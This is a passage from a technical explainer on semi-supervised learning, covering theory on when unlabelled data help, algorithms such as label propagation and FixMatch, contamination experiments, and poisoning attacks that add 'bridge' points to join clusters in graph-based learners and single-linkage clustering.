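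Ben-David and colleagues proved a similar limit for noisy labels and for classes made up of several intervals, and conjectured that it holds much more widely. They also argued that even under Rigollet's cluster assumption, unlabelled data reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of *d*, the number of dimensions. They compared the semi-supervised learner with a supervised one that divides the space into as many cells as there are clusters, each around its own centre. I don't think this comparison settles the question, because clusters need not fit such cells. The boundary between two cells is a straight line, which can't separate the interleaved half-moons.

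#### The replies

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, tested the conjecture on other classes of rules. They found that if the true rule belongs to a known finite list that includes "always 0" and "always 1", knowing p(x) reduces the number of labels needed by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. This comparison assumes the supervised learner is allowed to make twice as many errors as the learner that knows p(x). But as the set of possible rules becomes richer, the saving can grow without limit, even if nothing links the rule to p(x).

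In the kind of rule they used, each input is a row of switches, and the label is 1 if one particular switch is on. Suppose there are 10,000 switches that are each on 10% of the time, a few that are on half the time, and five labelled examples with labels 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. About 73 of the 10,000 will match all five labels by chance. Unlabelled examples show how often each switch is on, so the learner can ignore the rare ones and focus on the few common ones. If the true switch is a rare one, always answering 0 is wrong only 10% of the time.

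Unlabelled data can help even without a link between p(x) and p(y|x). A learner that knows p(x) can tell which rules give nearly the same answers on the inputs that actually occur, so it has fewer to choose between, although p(x) doesn't reveal which rule is true.

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) replied in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that such large gains depend on how one counts the unlabelled data. In Darnstädt and colleagues' examples, the number of unlabelled points required grows without bound across the family of problems. But if the number of labels determines the number of unlabelled points, unlabelled data can't make an unlearnable problem learnable, because a learner given only labelled examples could ignore some of the labels. For example, if 100 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled examples are enough, then so are 10,100 labelled ones.

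Göpfert and colleagues constructed an example with only two possible inputs in which unlabelled data speed up learning. The more common input usually has label 1 and the rarer one usually has label 0, so a learner can classify both without labels by counting which occurs more often. If the two are almost equally common, the learner may need an enormous sample to tell which is more common. They avoided this problem by making the labels noisier as the frequencies approach each other, so that a wrong choice adds less error when it is harder to avoid. With *l* labelled and *l*² unlabelled examples, the excess error then falls as 1/*l*, compared with 1/√*l* for labelled examples alone. For 100 labels, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants.

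In this example, p(x) completely determines the best labels. Göpfert and colleagues also proved that, for a broad family of problems, knowing p(x) doesn't improve the rate if even a small region can have either label regardless of p(x). They describe their examples as artificial and leave open whether the conditions under which knowing p(x) helps arise naturally.

### Why the direction of cause matters

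*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) offers an explanation for why p(x) and p(y|x) are linked in some tasks but not others. Sometimes the input causes the label, as when a doctor predicts a disease from a patient's age and exposure to asbestos. One process determines who is exposed, and a separate biological mechanism determines who falls ill. If the two are independent, learning more about p(x), who is exposed, reveals nothing about p(y|x), the risk at each level of exposure.

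Sometimes the label causes the input. A person decides to write a 7, and that decision produces the image. The mechanism is now p(x|y), the way each digit generates images, and with two classes the inputs follow

p(x) = p(y=0) · p(x|y=0) + p(y=1) · p(x|y=1)

The input distribution is a mixture of the two classes' distributions, so it carries information about both classes. If each class generates a compact group of images, the cluster assumption holds.

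Schölkopf and colleagues present this as a hypothesis rather than a theorem, and assume that no hidden factor influences both input and label. They support the hypothesis with a meta-analysis of results from three earlier studies. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports that results in language processing also support it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, semi-supervised learning can fail when the label causes the input. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) concludes only that it is possible "in principle" in this case. For example, the inputs in each of two classes can follow a bell curve, but the curves can overlap so much that there is no gap between the classes.

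Göpfert and colleagues point out that when p(x) and p(y|x) are independent, p(x) is useless for estimating p(y|x) but may still help in choosing a classifier, because it shows where mistakes would be frequent. The factor of two in Ben-David and colleagues' threshold task is a gain of this kind.

### Wrong models of good data

Unlabelled data can also do harm when each class forms a single group. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, two equally common classes form bell curves centred at 0 and 4, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The best boundary is at about 1.7 and misclassifies 8.5% of inputs. The sparsest point between the peaks is at about 2.4, because the wider curve spreads further to the left. A boundary there misclassifies about 11%. In another example, with triangular distributions, the sparsest boundary has about twice the error of the best one. A supervised learner would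 approach the best boundary after a modest number of labels, while a learner that always places its boundary at the sparsest point would stay at the higher error however many labels it received.

Generative classifiers model how each class produces its inputs, p(x|y), and work backwards from an input to its probable class. Cozman and Cohen (2006), in *Risks of Semi-Supervised Learning*, show that unlabelled data can make such a classifier worse if its model is wrong.

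Suppose we want to sort photographs by which of two people they show, using two measurements of each photograph. The first averages −3 indoors and +3 outdoors, and the second averages −1 for one person and +1 for the other. Both vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1, and all four combinations of person and setting are equally common. The model wrongly assumes that each person's photographs form one round group.

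When trained on labelled photographs alone, the model centres one group on each person and has an error of about 16%, the lowest possible. But the difference between indoor and outdoor photographs is three times as large as the difference between the two people, so groups centred on "indoors" and "outdoors" fit the unlabelled photographs much better. With enough unlabelled photographs, the better fit to them outweighs the poor fit to the labels. The model then separates indoor from outdoor photographs and identifies the person correctly only about half the time. A model that allowed two groups per person would not have this problem.

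### Unlabelled data from the wrong classes

The theorems assume that labelled and unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution, an assumption that scraped data rarely satisfy. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Oliver and colleagues, 2018) found that performance can drop substantially when the unlabelled set contains examples from outside the classes of interest.

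Some tests of this effect are confounded because they fix the size of the unlabelled set. Each outside image then replaces a useful one, so accuracy might fall only because fewer useful images remain. To avoid this, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Score*, kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in the unlabelled set and added images from elsewhere. They used 40 labels and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images when half the unlabelled set came from outside. FlexMatch is a variant of FixMatch that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class.

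| Source of added images | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 other classes) | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| STL-10 | 63.4% | 68.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% | 69.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67.8% | 70.5% |
| Random noise | 69.0% | 71.0% |

Images that resemble the real classes reduced accuracy the most. House numbers (SVHN) barely affected FixMatch but lowered FlexMatch's accuracy by almost ten points, so the paper's summary that best accuracy stayed within 3% under SVHN contamination doesn't hold for FlexMatch. Standard deviations between runs were about 2 to 6 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. At 10% contamination, several sources appeared to improve FixMatch's accuracy, but those gains were also within that range.

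Late in training, an outside image from CIFAR-100 was only about 2% as likely as a CIFAR-10 image to pass the confidence threshold, yet FixMatch's accuracy fell by nearly nine points. More CIFAR-100 images may have passed earlier, when the model was less accurate. Dilution may also have contributed. The number of training steps was fixed, so if batches were random draws from the enlarged set, the model saw half as many CIFAR-10 images. But adding house-number images dilutes the data just as much and lowers FixMatch's accuracy by less than one point, so dilution probably doesn't explain most of the loss.

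Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary accuracy can hide damage to the learning process. Their clearest evidence is an index of how unevenly the model distributes its predictions on unlabelled images among the classes. For FixMatch with house numbers among the unlabelled images, the index rose from 0.14 to 0.55. A model that spread its predictions equally over fewer than six of the ten classes would have about the same score. I'm not convinced that this shows damage, because the index includes predictions on the house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. If the model assigns most of them to one or two classes, the index rises even if its predictions on real CIFAR-10 images haven't changed.

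The experiments also don't show that contaminated unlabelled data are worse than none, because they include no model trained on the 40 labels alone. The FixMatch baseline was weak, with 29% error on clean data compared with the 5% that Carlini reports, so the size of the losses may not carry over to better-trained models.

### What a few labels can check

Developers who set some labels aside for testing may still miss these failures. If the true accuracy is 71%, a test on 40 examples has a standard error of about 7 points, which could easily hide the nine-point loss that CIFAR-100 images caused. Those 40 labels would also no longer be available for training.

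Checking the cluster assumption itself is harder. Suppose a region containing 1% of inputs belongs to a different class from the rest of its cluster. There is a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) that 40 randomly chosen labelled examples all miss that region. For a region with 0.1% of inputs, the chance is 96%. Even if all 40 labels agree with the clusters, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of inputs violate the assumption. Lowering that figure below 1% would take about 300 labels, and semi-supervised learning is meant to avoid collecting so many.

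Ben-David and colleagues call the lack of any reliable way to check such assumptions a "dire deficiency" of the field. An attacker can exploit this by adding unlabelled points, which change the clusters the learner finds but leave the labelled examples unchanged. Any check that uses only the labelled examples therefore gives the same result as before.

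## How algorithms turn the assumptions into labels

Some algorithms compare inputs directly, link similar examples in a graph, and spread labels along the links. Neural networks, which usually don't use such a graph, learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far their outputs are from the desired ones. Designers add the assumptions to that loss as extra terms. In both cases, the label of an unlabelled example depends partly on the guesses for the examples around it.

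### Spreading labels along a graph

The best-known graph method is label propagation. Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, link every pair of examples, labelled or not, with a strength that depends on distance:

S_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / σ²)

This Gaussian similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows. The length scale σ controls how quickly it falls.

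Each example also has a value f between 0 and 1. Labelled examples of class A keep the value 0 and those of class B the value 1. The algorithm chooses all the other values to minimise an energy:

E(f) = (1/2) Σ S_ij (f_i − f_j)²

A pair of points adds much energy only if the points are similar but have different values, so the energy encodes the smoothness assumption that similar points should have similar values. Values can change without adding much energy only where similarities are low, which means across gaps in the data.

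At the minimum, each unlabelled value is the average of the other values, weighted by similarity. To write this for all unlabelled examples at once, let S_uu hold the similarities among them, S_ul their similarities to the labelled examples, and y_l the known labels. D_uu is a diagonal matrix with each unlabelled example's total similarity to all examples. The averaging condition is D_uu f_u = S_uu f_u + S_ul y_l, which gives

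f_u = (D_uu − S_uu)⁻¹ S_ul y_l

An example goes into class B if its value is above ½. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) uses the same formula to work out how an attacker could change the predictions.

Zhu and colleagues also interpret the values of f as voltages in an electrical circuit. Each link is a resistor that conducts better the more similar its two examples are. The labelled examples of class A connect to ground, and those of class B connect to a 1-volt source. The voltage at each unlabelled example is its f.

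In the earlier road example, A's labelled house is at 0, B's is at 10, and the unlabelled houses are at 1 to 6 and at 8.5. If σ is 1, the resistance is about 2.7 between adjacent houses from 0 to 6, 518 between 6 and 8.5, and 9.5 between 8.5 and 10. About 96% of the voltage drop therefore falls between 6 and 8.5. The house at 6 is at 0.03 volts and the house at 8.5 is at 0.98, so the boundary lies between them, as it did under the nearest-first rule.

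Zhu and colleagues show that as σ shrinks towards zero, the closest neighbour outweighs all the others and label propagation turns into the nearest-first rule. They recommend this only for classes that are extremely well separated. As σ grows very large, all similarities approach 1, and with one labelled example per class, every value approaches ½. The method needs a σ in between, but the labelled examples can't determine it in the usual way because the method always fits them perfectly. Zhu and colleagues choose the σ that brings the values of the unlabelled examples closest to 0 or 1.

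On real data, the cut-off at ½ tends to put far too many examples in one class. One remedy is to rescale the values until the classes have the expected proportions. This adds the assumption that someone knows those proportions or can estimate them from the labeled examples.

### A rule for new inputs

Label propagation gives values only to the examples in the graph, so a photograph that arrives later has none. Belkin, Niyogi and Sindhwani (2006), in *Manifold Regularization*, solve this by learning a function f that gives an output for any input. It minimises

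(1/l) Σ V(x_i, y_i, f) + γ_A ‖f‖² + (γ_I / (l+u)²) Σ S_ij (f(x_i) − f(x_j))²

The first term measures errors on the *l* labelled examples. The second penalises functions that are complicated anywhere in the input space. The third is the graph energy again, computed over all *l* + *u* examples, and encodes the manifold assumption.

The second term is needed because the examples cover only scattered points of the manifold, and many functions agree on those points but differ elsewhere. It also offers some protection if the manifold assumption is false, because a small γ_I returns the method to ordinary supervised learning.

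### Rewarding confident outputs

A neural network classifier gives a probability for each class. Entropy measures how undecided those probabilities are:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

*Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, by Grandvalet and Bengio, adds the entropy of the model's outputs on unlabelled examples to the loss, weighted by λ. With two classes, the entropy for one example is 0.69 when the model assigns each class a probability of 50%, and 0.06 when it assigns 99% to one class and 1% to the other.

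Minimising entropy favours low-density separation without estimating any density. A classifier is least certain near its decision boundary, so a boundary that runs through a dense group of examples produces high total entropy. Suppose the one for the houses is 88% sure one unit away from the boundary. The entropies of the seven unlabelled houses add up to about 1.6 if the boundary is at 3.5, in the middle of the row, but 0.6 if it is at 7.25, in the gap.

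The calculation fixes how sharply the classifier can switch between labels. A more flexible classifier could switch abruptly between two neighbouring houses and assign both labels with certainty, so the entropy would be low wherever the boundary was. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore add a smoothness penalty.

They also tested a case where the cluster assumption is false, by generating two clusters and drawing the true boundary through the middle of each. A generative model got steadily worse as they added unlabelled examples. Entropy minimisation did about as well as training on the labels alone, because they chose λ by testing on held-out labelled examples, which led them to a value near zero. They had at least 50 labels for two classes, and 40 labels for ten classes would guide the choice of λ much less reliably.

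In the same paper, a graph method similar to label propagation had an error of 27%, against 8% for entropy minimisation, on 50-dimensional inputs with 50 labels and 1,500 unlabelled examples. Grandvalet and Bengio acknowledge that this setting was very unfavourable to graph methods. A more revealing test was recognising seven expressions in photographs of faces, where the graph method had an error of 64%, against 52% for entropy minimisation. The collection had several pictures of each person, so a picture's nearest neighbours probably showed the same person with a different expression.

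#### Guessed labels

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, proposed an even simpler method. At every training step, the network's most probable class for an unlabelled example becomes its guessed label, and the network trains on it as if it were true. The loss is

loss on labelled examples + α(t) · loss on guessed labels

The weight α(t) starts at zero, when the guesses are poor, and rises gradually to 3. The method uses no confidence threshold. With 600 labelled handwritten digits from MNIST, guessed labels reduced the error from 8.6% to 5.0%.

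Lee calls the method equivalent to entropy minimisation, since training on the most probable class makes outputs more decided. Grandvalet and Bengio had likewise described self-training as a case of their own criterion. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* names low-density separation and the cluster assumption as the assumptions behind Lee's method. <br>

The 2024 review adds that Lee doesn't mention these assumptions explicitly, but Lee's paper has a whole section on low-density separation.

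Lee's method and entropy minimisation differ in how strongly they train on uncertain guesses. Suppose a two-class network gives one class a probability of 51%. If the two losses have equal weight, training on the guessed label changes the output about 49 times as strongly as entropy minimisation does. Lee's method therefore learns a lot from guesses that are little better than chance, which is a good reason to add a confidence threshold.

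### Rewarding stable outputs

Consistency regularisation takes two randomly altered copies of an unlabelled image and penalises the difference between the network's outputs for them:

‖p(y | first copy) − p(y | second copy)‖²

The assumption is that the alterations don't change the true label. This is the smoothness assumption applied to neighbours in Wei and colleagues' sense, so a photograph and its mirror image count as close even if their pixels differ greatly.

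People choose the alterations, and their choices add knowledge that the unlabelled data don't contain. For example, they know that an image of a horse still shows a horse when mirrored, but that an image of a 2 no longer shows a 2. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019), which introduced the method UDA, therefore calls for realistic alterations that preserve the label.

A network that gave the same output for every image would be consistent but useless, and the loss on the labelled examples rules this out. Some methods also use steadier targets than a single second output. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, for example, combines the network's outputs from earlier passes through the data to form the target.

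#### The most damaging small change

Random changes rarely move an input far in the direction where a network is weakest. In a space with 3,072 dimensions, a random change typically has only about 2% of its length along any one chosen direction. This helps explain why networks that tolerate random noise still misclassify adversarial examples.

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, look for that direction and penalise the change it causes. For each input x, they find the alteration r, no longer than ε, that changes the output most:

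r* = the r with ‖r‖ ≤ ε that maximises D[p(y|x), p(y|x + r)]

D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and its value at r* becomes the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training needs the true label to find the worst change. Virtual adversarial training uses the network's current output instead, so it also works on unlabelled examples.

The search can't use the slope of D to choose a direction, because D is at its minimum when r is zero and its slope there is zero. *Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019) explains that the algorithm uses the curvature of D instead. It starts with a random direction and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix of second derivatives, which brings it closer to the most sensitive direction at each step. Training takes at most about three times as long as usual.

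Miyato and colleagues show the effect on a two-dimensional dataset. At first the network gave different labels to points in the same cluster, and the penalty was high where those labels met. As training reduced the penalty, the labels within each cluster became more uniform. They compare this to label propagation. But the penalty measures only how much the network's output changes near a point, so if the network is wrong about an image, the penalty encourages the same wrong answer for everything within ε of it.

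### One image through FixMatch

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines guessed labels with consistency. For an unlabelled image, such as a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse, it takes the model's prediction on a mildly altered copy and uses it as the label for training on a heavily altered copy.

1. **Weak alteration.** The program mirrors the photograph with a probability of 50% and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction, or four pixels.
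2. **Prediction.** The network gives this copy a 97% probability of "horse", 2% of "deer" and 1% of everything else.
3. **Threshold.** Because 97% is above the confidence threshold of 95%, "horse" becomes the guessed label. At 90%, the photograph would have no effect on this training step.
4. **Strong alteration.** The program makes a second copy of the original, distorts it with randomly chosen changes and blanks out a square of it.
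5. **Loss.** The network gives the second copy only a 40% probability of "horse". The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of that probability, −ln 0.40, or 0.92. The program adjusts the network to reduce it. At 80%, the loss would be 0.22.

For a batch of unlabelled images, the loss is

ℓ_u = (1/n) Σ 1(max q ≥ 0.95) · H(q̂, p(y | strongly altered copy))

Here n is the number of images in the batch, q is the model's output for the weakly altered copy, q̂ is the guessed label and H is the cross-entropy. The factor 1(…) is 1 if the guess passes the threshold and 0 otherwise. Rejected images still count towards n, so the unlabelled loss has little influence early in training, when few guesses pass. Sohn and colleagues found that FixMatch therefore didn't need a gradually rising weight like Lee's.

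The procedure relies on both assumptions. Following the smoothness assumption, it treats altered versions of an image as close to one another and gives them all the same guessed label. It also requires the model to predict a single class confidently, which relies on the cluster assumption and pushes the decision boundary away from the data, as entropy minimisation does.

Raising the threshold makes the accepted guesses more accurate but leaves fewer of them. In tests with 250 labels, 0.95 gave the lowest error, 0.97 and 0.99 were nearly as good, and a low threshold raised the error by more than 1.5 percentage points. *SemiScope* (2026), which classifies security data, searches for the best threshold for each task instead of fixing it in advance. With two classes, a threshold of 0.5 rejects nothing, because the more probable class always has a probability of at least 50%.

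### How MixMatch, UDA and FlexMatch differ

| Method | Source of the guess | Form of the guess | Guesses used | Training input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MixMatch | Several weakly altered copies, averaged | Sharpened probabilities | All | Blends of two examples |
| UDA | One weakly altered copy | Sharpened probabilities | Above 0.8 | Strongly altered copy |
| FixMatch | One weakly altered copy | A single class | At least 0.95 | Strongly altered copy |
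| FlexMatch | One weakly altered copy | A single class | Above a threshold for each class, at most 0.95 | Strongly altered copy |

Sharpening raises the largest probability without making it 100%. One common setting squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%.

MixMatch then blends pairs of examples, sometimes a labelled one with an unlabelled one, as *Combining MixMatch and Active Learning for Better Accuracy with Fewer Labels* (2019) describes. A blend of 70% horse photograph and 30% ship photograph gets the label "70% horse, 30% ship". Blending assumes more than the cluster assumption does, because outputs should now change steadily between examples, even across the gaps between clusters. *MixMatch* (2019) uses squared error instead of cross-entropy for the guessed labels. A badly wrong guess then does less damage, because the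 squared difference between two sets of probabilities can't exceed 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

*FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lowers the confidence threshold for classes that are hard for the network to learn. It counts how many unlabelled images the network has put in each class with high confidence. Suppose that late in training the count is 5,000 for cars, the highest of any class, and 2,500 for cats. The ratio x is then 0.5, and the threshold for cats becomes 0.95 · x/(2 − x), or about 0.32. Thresholds for all classes start near zero, so even low-confidence predictions are used as labels at first.

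A low count indicates a hard class only if the classes are about equally common. On SVHN, where some digits are much more frequent than others, FlexMatch had an error of 8.2% with 40 labels, compared with 3.8% for FixMatch. On CIFAR-10, whose classes are equally common, FlexMatch had the lower error, at 5.0% compared with 7.5%.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they depend heavily on the implementation. In Sohn and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, MixMatch had an error of 48%, UDA 29%, and FixMatch 11% or 14%, depending on which strong alterations it used. The 5% that Carlini gives for FixMatch matches Sohn and colleagues' result for 250 labels. When Zhang and colleagues ran UDA again with 40 labels, its error was 11% instead of 29%. They reported the best result from any point in training, which lowers every method's reported error, so scores from the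 two papers aren't directly comparable.

### How guessed labels spread

At the start of training, a network is likely to be confident only about images that resemble the labelled ones. Its guessed labels for these images become training targets, and strong alterations extend each target to a wider range of images. The network then becomes confident about more images, and its guesses for those become the next targets. Labels spread outward from the labelled examples through nearby data, much as they do under the nearest-first rule, but which images count as nearby now depends on the alterations and on features that change during training.

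The choice of labelled images strongly affects accuracy. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with one labelled image per class. Median accuracy was 78% when the labelled images were highly typical, 65% when they were moderately typical, and 10%, no better than chance, when they were outliers. All the runs used the same unlabelled images, so the difference came from the labelled ones.

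Unlike the nearest-first rule, FixMatch can revise its predictions. In a standard run, it samples each CIFAR-10 image about 9,400 times and predicts its label again each time. Correctly labelled neighbours can therefore fix a mistake, under the conditions in Wei and colleagues' theorem. But a confident wrong prediction also trains the network to repeat it, which researchers call confirmation bias.

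The guesses outnumber the labels. A training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. If 90% of the guesses pass the threshold and 5% of those are wrong, the step includes about 20 wrong targets. When there are only 40 labels, every step draws its 64 labelled images from the same 40, so training on them can't correct mistakes in parts of the data that contain no labelled example.

Strong alterations help limit this feedback. When Sohn and colleagues replaced them with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. The threshold also helps, but only while confidence indicates correctness. When it doesn't, Chen and colleagues note, the training signal can become systematically misleading. An attacker who can make the network confident enough in a wrong answer can get that answer past the threshold.

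### Newer methods and current accuracy

Much recent work is about choosing guesses better or using the rejected ones. CoVar (2026) selects guesses by variance as well as confidence. RegMixMatch (2025) blends low-confidence examples with others, in the style of MixMatch, instead of discarding them.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied which images the threshold rejects. Halfway through a FixMatch run on CIFAR-100, they divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones, where 1 means halfway between two classes. They measured distance in the network's own features, from which it also computes its confidence, so some link between distance and confidence is unsurprising. Still, the result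 shows that a threshold gives the network little training in the region where the exact position of the boundary matters most.

The add-on Boundary Refinement and Correction (BRC) trains a small second network to propose a corrected label for each rejected image and score how useful the image would be for training. To train this network, BRC updates the classifier in a trial step with the corrected labels, then checks whether it improves on labelled images and on images whose labels were guessed with high confidence. Only the rejected images with the highest scores return to training.

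Accepting more guesses helps much less than BRC does. Lowering FlexMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 raised accuracy on images near the boundary from 33.3% to 34.2%, while BRC raised it to 46.1%. Correcting the guesses also matters. When Jiang and colleagues returned selected images to RegMixMatch with their original guesses, the error rose from 39.6% to 44.5%.

The table shows accuracy for FixMatch, for the best of five existing methods, and for the best of the same five with BRC. TissueMNIST consists of microscope images of kidney cells.

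| Dataset and number of labels | FixMatch | Best existing method | Best with BRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 46.8% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 labels | 68.5% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| STL-10, 40 labels | 81.2% | 88.5% | 91.9% |
| STL-10, 100 labels | 94.0% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| TissueMNIST, 100 labels | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| TissueMNIST, 200 labels | 46.8% | 47.5% | 48.1% |

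BRC reduced the average error in all 30 combinations of method and setting, by a mean of 1.5 percentage points. Many of the individual reductions are smaller than the variation between runs, but a reduction in all 30 is unlikely to be due to chance.

Better semi-supervised algorithms account for only part of the progress since 2021. With 40 labels on STL-10, FixMatch reached 64% accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 81% in Jiang and colleagues' tests. Much of the difference is probably because Jiang and colleagues start from pretrained networks, which already have useful features before they see any labels. Pretraining helps less on the kidney cells, where even 200 labels leave more than half the images misclassified. One possible reason is that the cell types don't form separate clusters in the features.

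BRC also remains vulnerable to confirmation bias because its check treats confident guesses as reliable. If many of those guesses are wrong in the same way, a correction that agrees with them can look like an improvement.

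## Adding points that join separate clusters

Semi-supervised learners treat a gap in the data as a likely boundary between classes. An attacker who can add unlabelled points can fill that gap with a bridge, a series of points that joins two clusters. Labels then spread from one cluster to the other, even though the attacker hasn't changed any labels or moved any existing examples.

### A bridge on the road

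In the road example, the nearest-first rule gives the house at 8.5 to class B, whose labelled house is at 10. Suppose an attacker adds unlabelled points at 7 and 8. The first six steps stay the same, and the rule then continues along the bridge:

| Step | Point taken | Nearest labelled point | Distance | Label copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 1 | A |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 | A |
| 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 0.5 | A |

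The house at 8.5 changes from B to A, and the boundary for later inputs moves from 7.25 to 9.25.

A single point would also work. A point at 7.25 divides the gap between 6 and 8.5 into two steps of 1.25. Both are shorter than the 1.5 between 8.5 and 10, so A's label arrives first. Any position between 7 and 7.5 has the same effect, but that range is only a twentieth of the road, so a randomly placed point would probably fail.

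Adding the points at 7 and 8 affects label propagation differently. In the circuit picture, with A at 0 volts, B at 1 volt and a length scale σ of 1, the house at 8.5 drops from 0.98 to 0.70 volts and stays in B, while the house at 6 rises from 0.03 to 0.52 volts and joins B. With the gap filled, the voltage changes steadily along the row and happens to cross ½ just before the house at 6.

If σ is 0.5, long links conduct much less than short ones. The house at 8.5 then drops to 0.05 volts and joins A, as it does under the nearest-first rule. The bridge moves the boundary out of the gap in both cases, but its new position depends on the algorithm and the algorithm's settings. An attacker who wants to change the label of one house therefore has to know or guess both.

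### One point in a circuit

The effect of a single point is easiest to calculate for a chain of four examples, A–u–v–B, in which only A and B have labels. The three links have resistances of 1, 10 and 5. This time A has the value 1 and B the value 0, so a value above ½ means class A. The value of v is the resistance between v and B as a share of the total:

5 / (1 + 10 + 5) = 5/16 = 0.31

So v belongs to class B.

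The attacker now adds one unlabelled example midway between u and v. With Gaussian similarities, a link of length d has a resistance of exp(d²/σ²), so halving the length reduces the resistance to its fourth root. Each half of the new path has a resistance of 10^(1/4), or 1.78, and the whole path has 2 × 10^(1/4) = 3.56. This path runs parallel to the old link, and the two together have a resistance of

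(10 × 3.56) / (10 + 3.56) = 2.62

The value of v rises to 5 / (1 + 2.62 + 5) = 0.58, and v changes to class A.

This calculation ignores links from the new point to other nodes and the original links that skip a neighbour. Including them doesn't change the outcome here. A resistance of 1 corresponds to a distance of zero, so u is an exact duplicate of A's example. If the examples lie on a straight line and we include every link, v goes from 0.49 to 0.71.

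Because of the fourth root, a wide gap also loses more of its resistance than a narrow one. In the road example, adding one point in the middle of the gap between 6 and 8.5 would reduce the gap's resistance from 518 to about 9.

### Bridges against single-linkage clustering

Researchers first studied bridges as attacks on clustering algorithms, which group data without labels. One such algorithm, single-linkage clustering, is closely related to the nearest-first rule. It starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest members. It stops when that distance exceeds a cut-off.

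Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, chose this algorithm because security researchers often used it, for example to group malicious programs. They credit the idea of bridging to earlier work by Dutrisac and Skillicorn. Their attacker knows the data, the features, the algorithm and its settings. It can add a limited number of points but can't alter existing ones, and it wants to change the clustering as much as possible. The measure of damage is

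d = ‖YYᵀ − Y′Y′ᵀ‖

where Y records which original point is in which cluster before the attack, and Y′ records the same afterwards. It grows with the number of pairs of points that share a cluster in one result but not in the other.

The attacker's perfect knowledge is an advantage, but the set-up also favours the defender. After each added point, the algorithm may choose the number of clusters that brings the result closest to the original one. A real algorithm could not do this because it would not know the original result. The damage could be greater if the algorithm chose the number in a more realistic way.

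Trying every possible position for an attack point would take far too long. But the cut-off has removed k − 1 links between the k clusters, and the middle of each link is a natural place for a bridge. Biggio and colleagues compared three ways to choose among these k − 1 candidates. The slowest reruns the clustering with each candidate and keeps the most damaging one. A faster method assumes that a candidate will merge the clusters on either side and estimates the damage from that. The third also estimates the damage, but gives every point a probability of belonging to each cluster, so it can start a bridge between two large clusters even if the gap is too wide for one point to close.

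The table shows the results for the third version, averaged over five runs. The artificial data form banana-shaped clusters in two dimensions. The malware data describe each program's web traffic with six numbers, and the digits are MNIST images of 0, 1 and 6.

| Data | Original points | Added points | Pieces per original cluster | Original clusters per final cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
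| Artificial | 80 | 20 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| Malware | 475 | 25 | 2.76 | 1.12 |
| Digits | 990 | 10 | 33.9 | 1.02 |

Surprisingly, the bridging attack mostly broke clusters apart, probably because one cut-off applies to the whole dataset. To separate two bridged clusters again, the algorithm has to lower the cut-off until it breaks the bridge's short links, which also breaks every longer link inside the original clusters.

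The digits were the most fragile. Adding about two images (0.2% of the data) raised the number of clusters from 3 to 100, the most that Biggio and colleagues allowed. Hardly any of these clusters mixed different digits, so a semi-supervised learner could still label them correctly if each contained a labelled example. But with 40 labelled examples, at least 60 of the 100 clusters would have none.

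Random points had no effect on the malware or digit clusters, because each one was so far from the rest that it formed its own cluster. The digit images have 784 dimensions, one for each pixel, and a random image in that space is almost never between two clusters. The first bridge images, however, looked like the digits they were meant to connect. High dimension therefore protects against attackers who add points at random, but an attacker who knows where the clusters are can still join them.

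In a second experiment, Biggio and colleagues altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that they would join the cluster of 6s. This worked when they moved each image by a distance of up to 3 or 4, and many still looked like 3s at that distance. When they moved the images further, some of the 3s separated from the 6s again, because a few altered images that had served as bridges for the others were now too far away to connect them. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker could alter only those few images, but they didn't test this.

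### Bridges made of working malware

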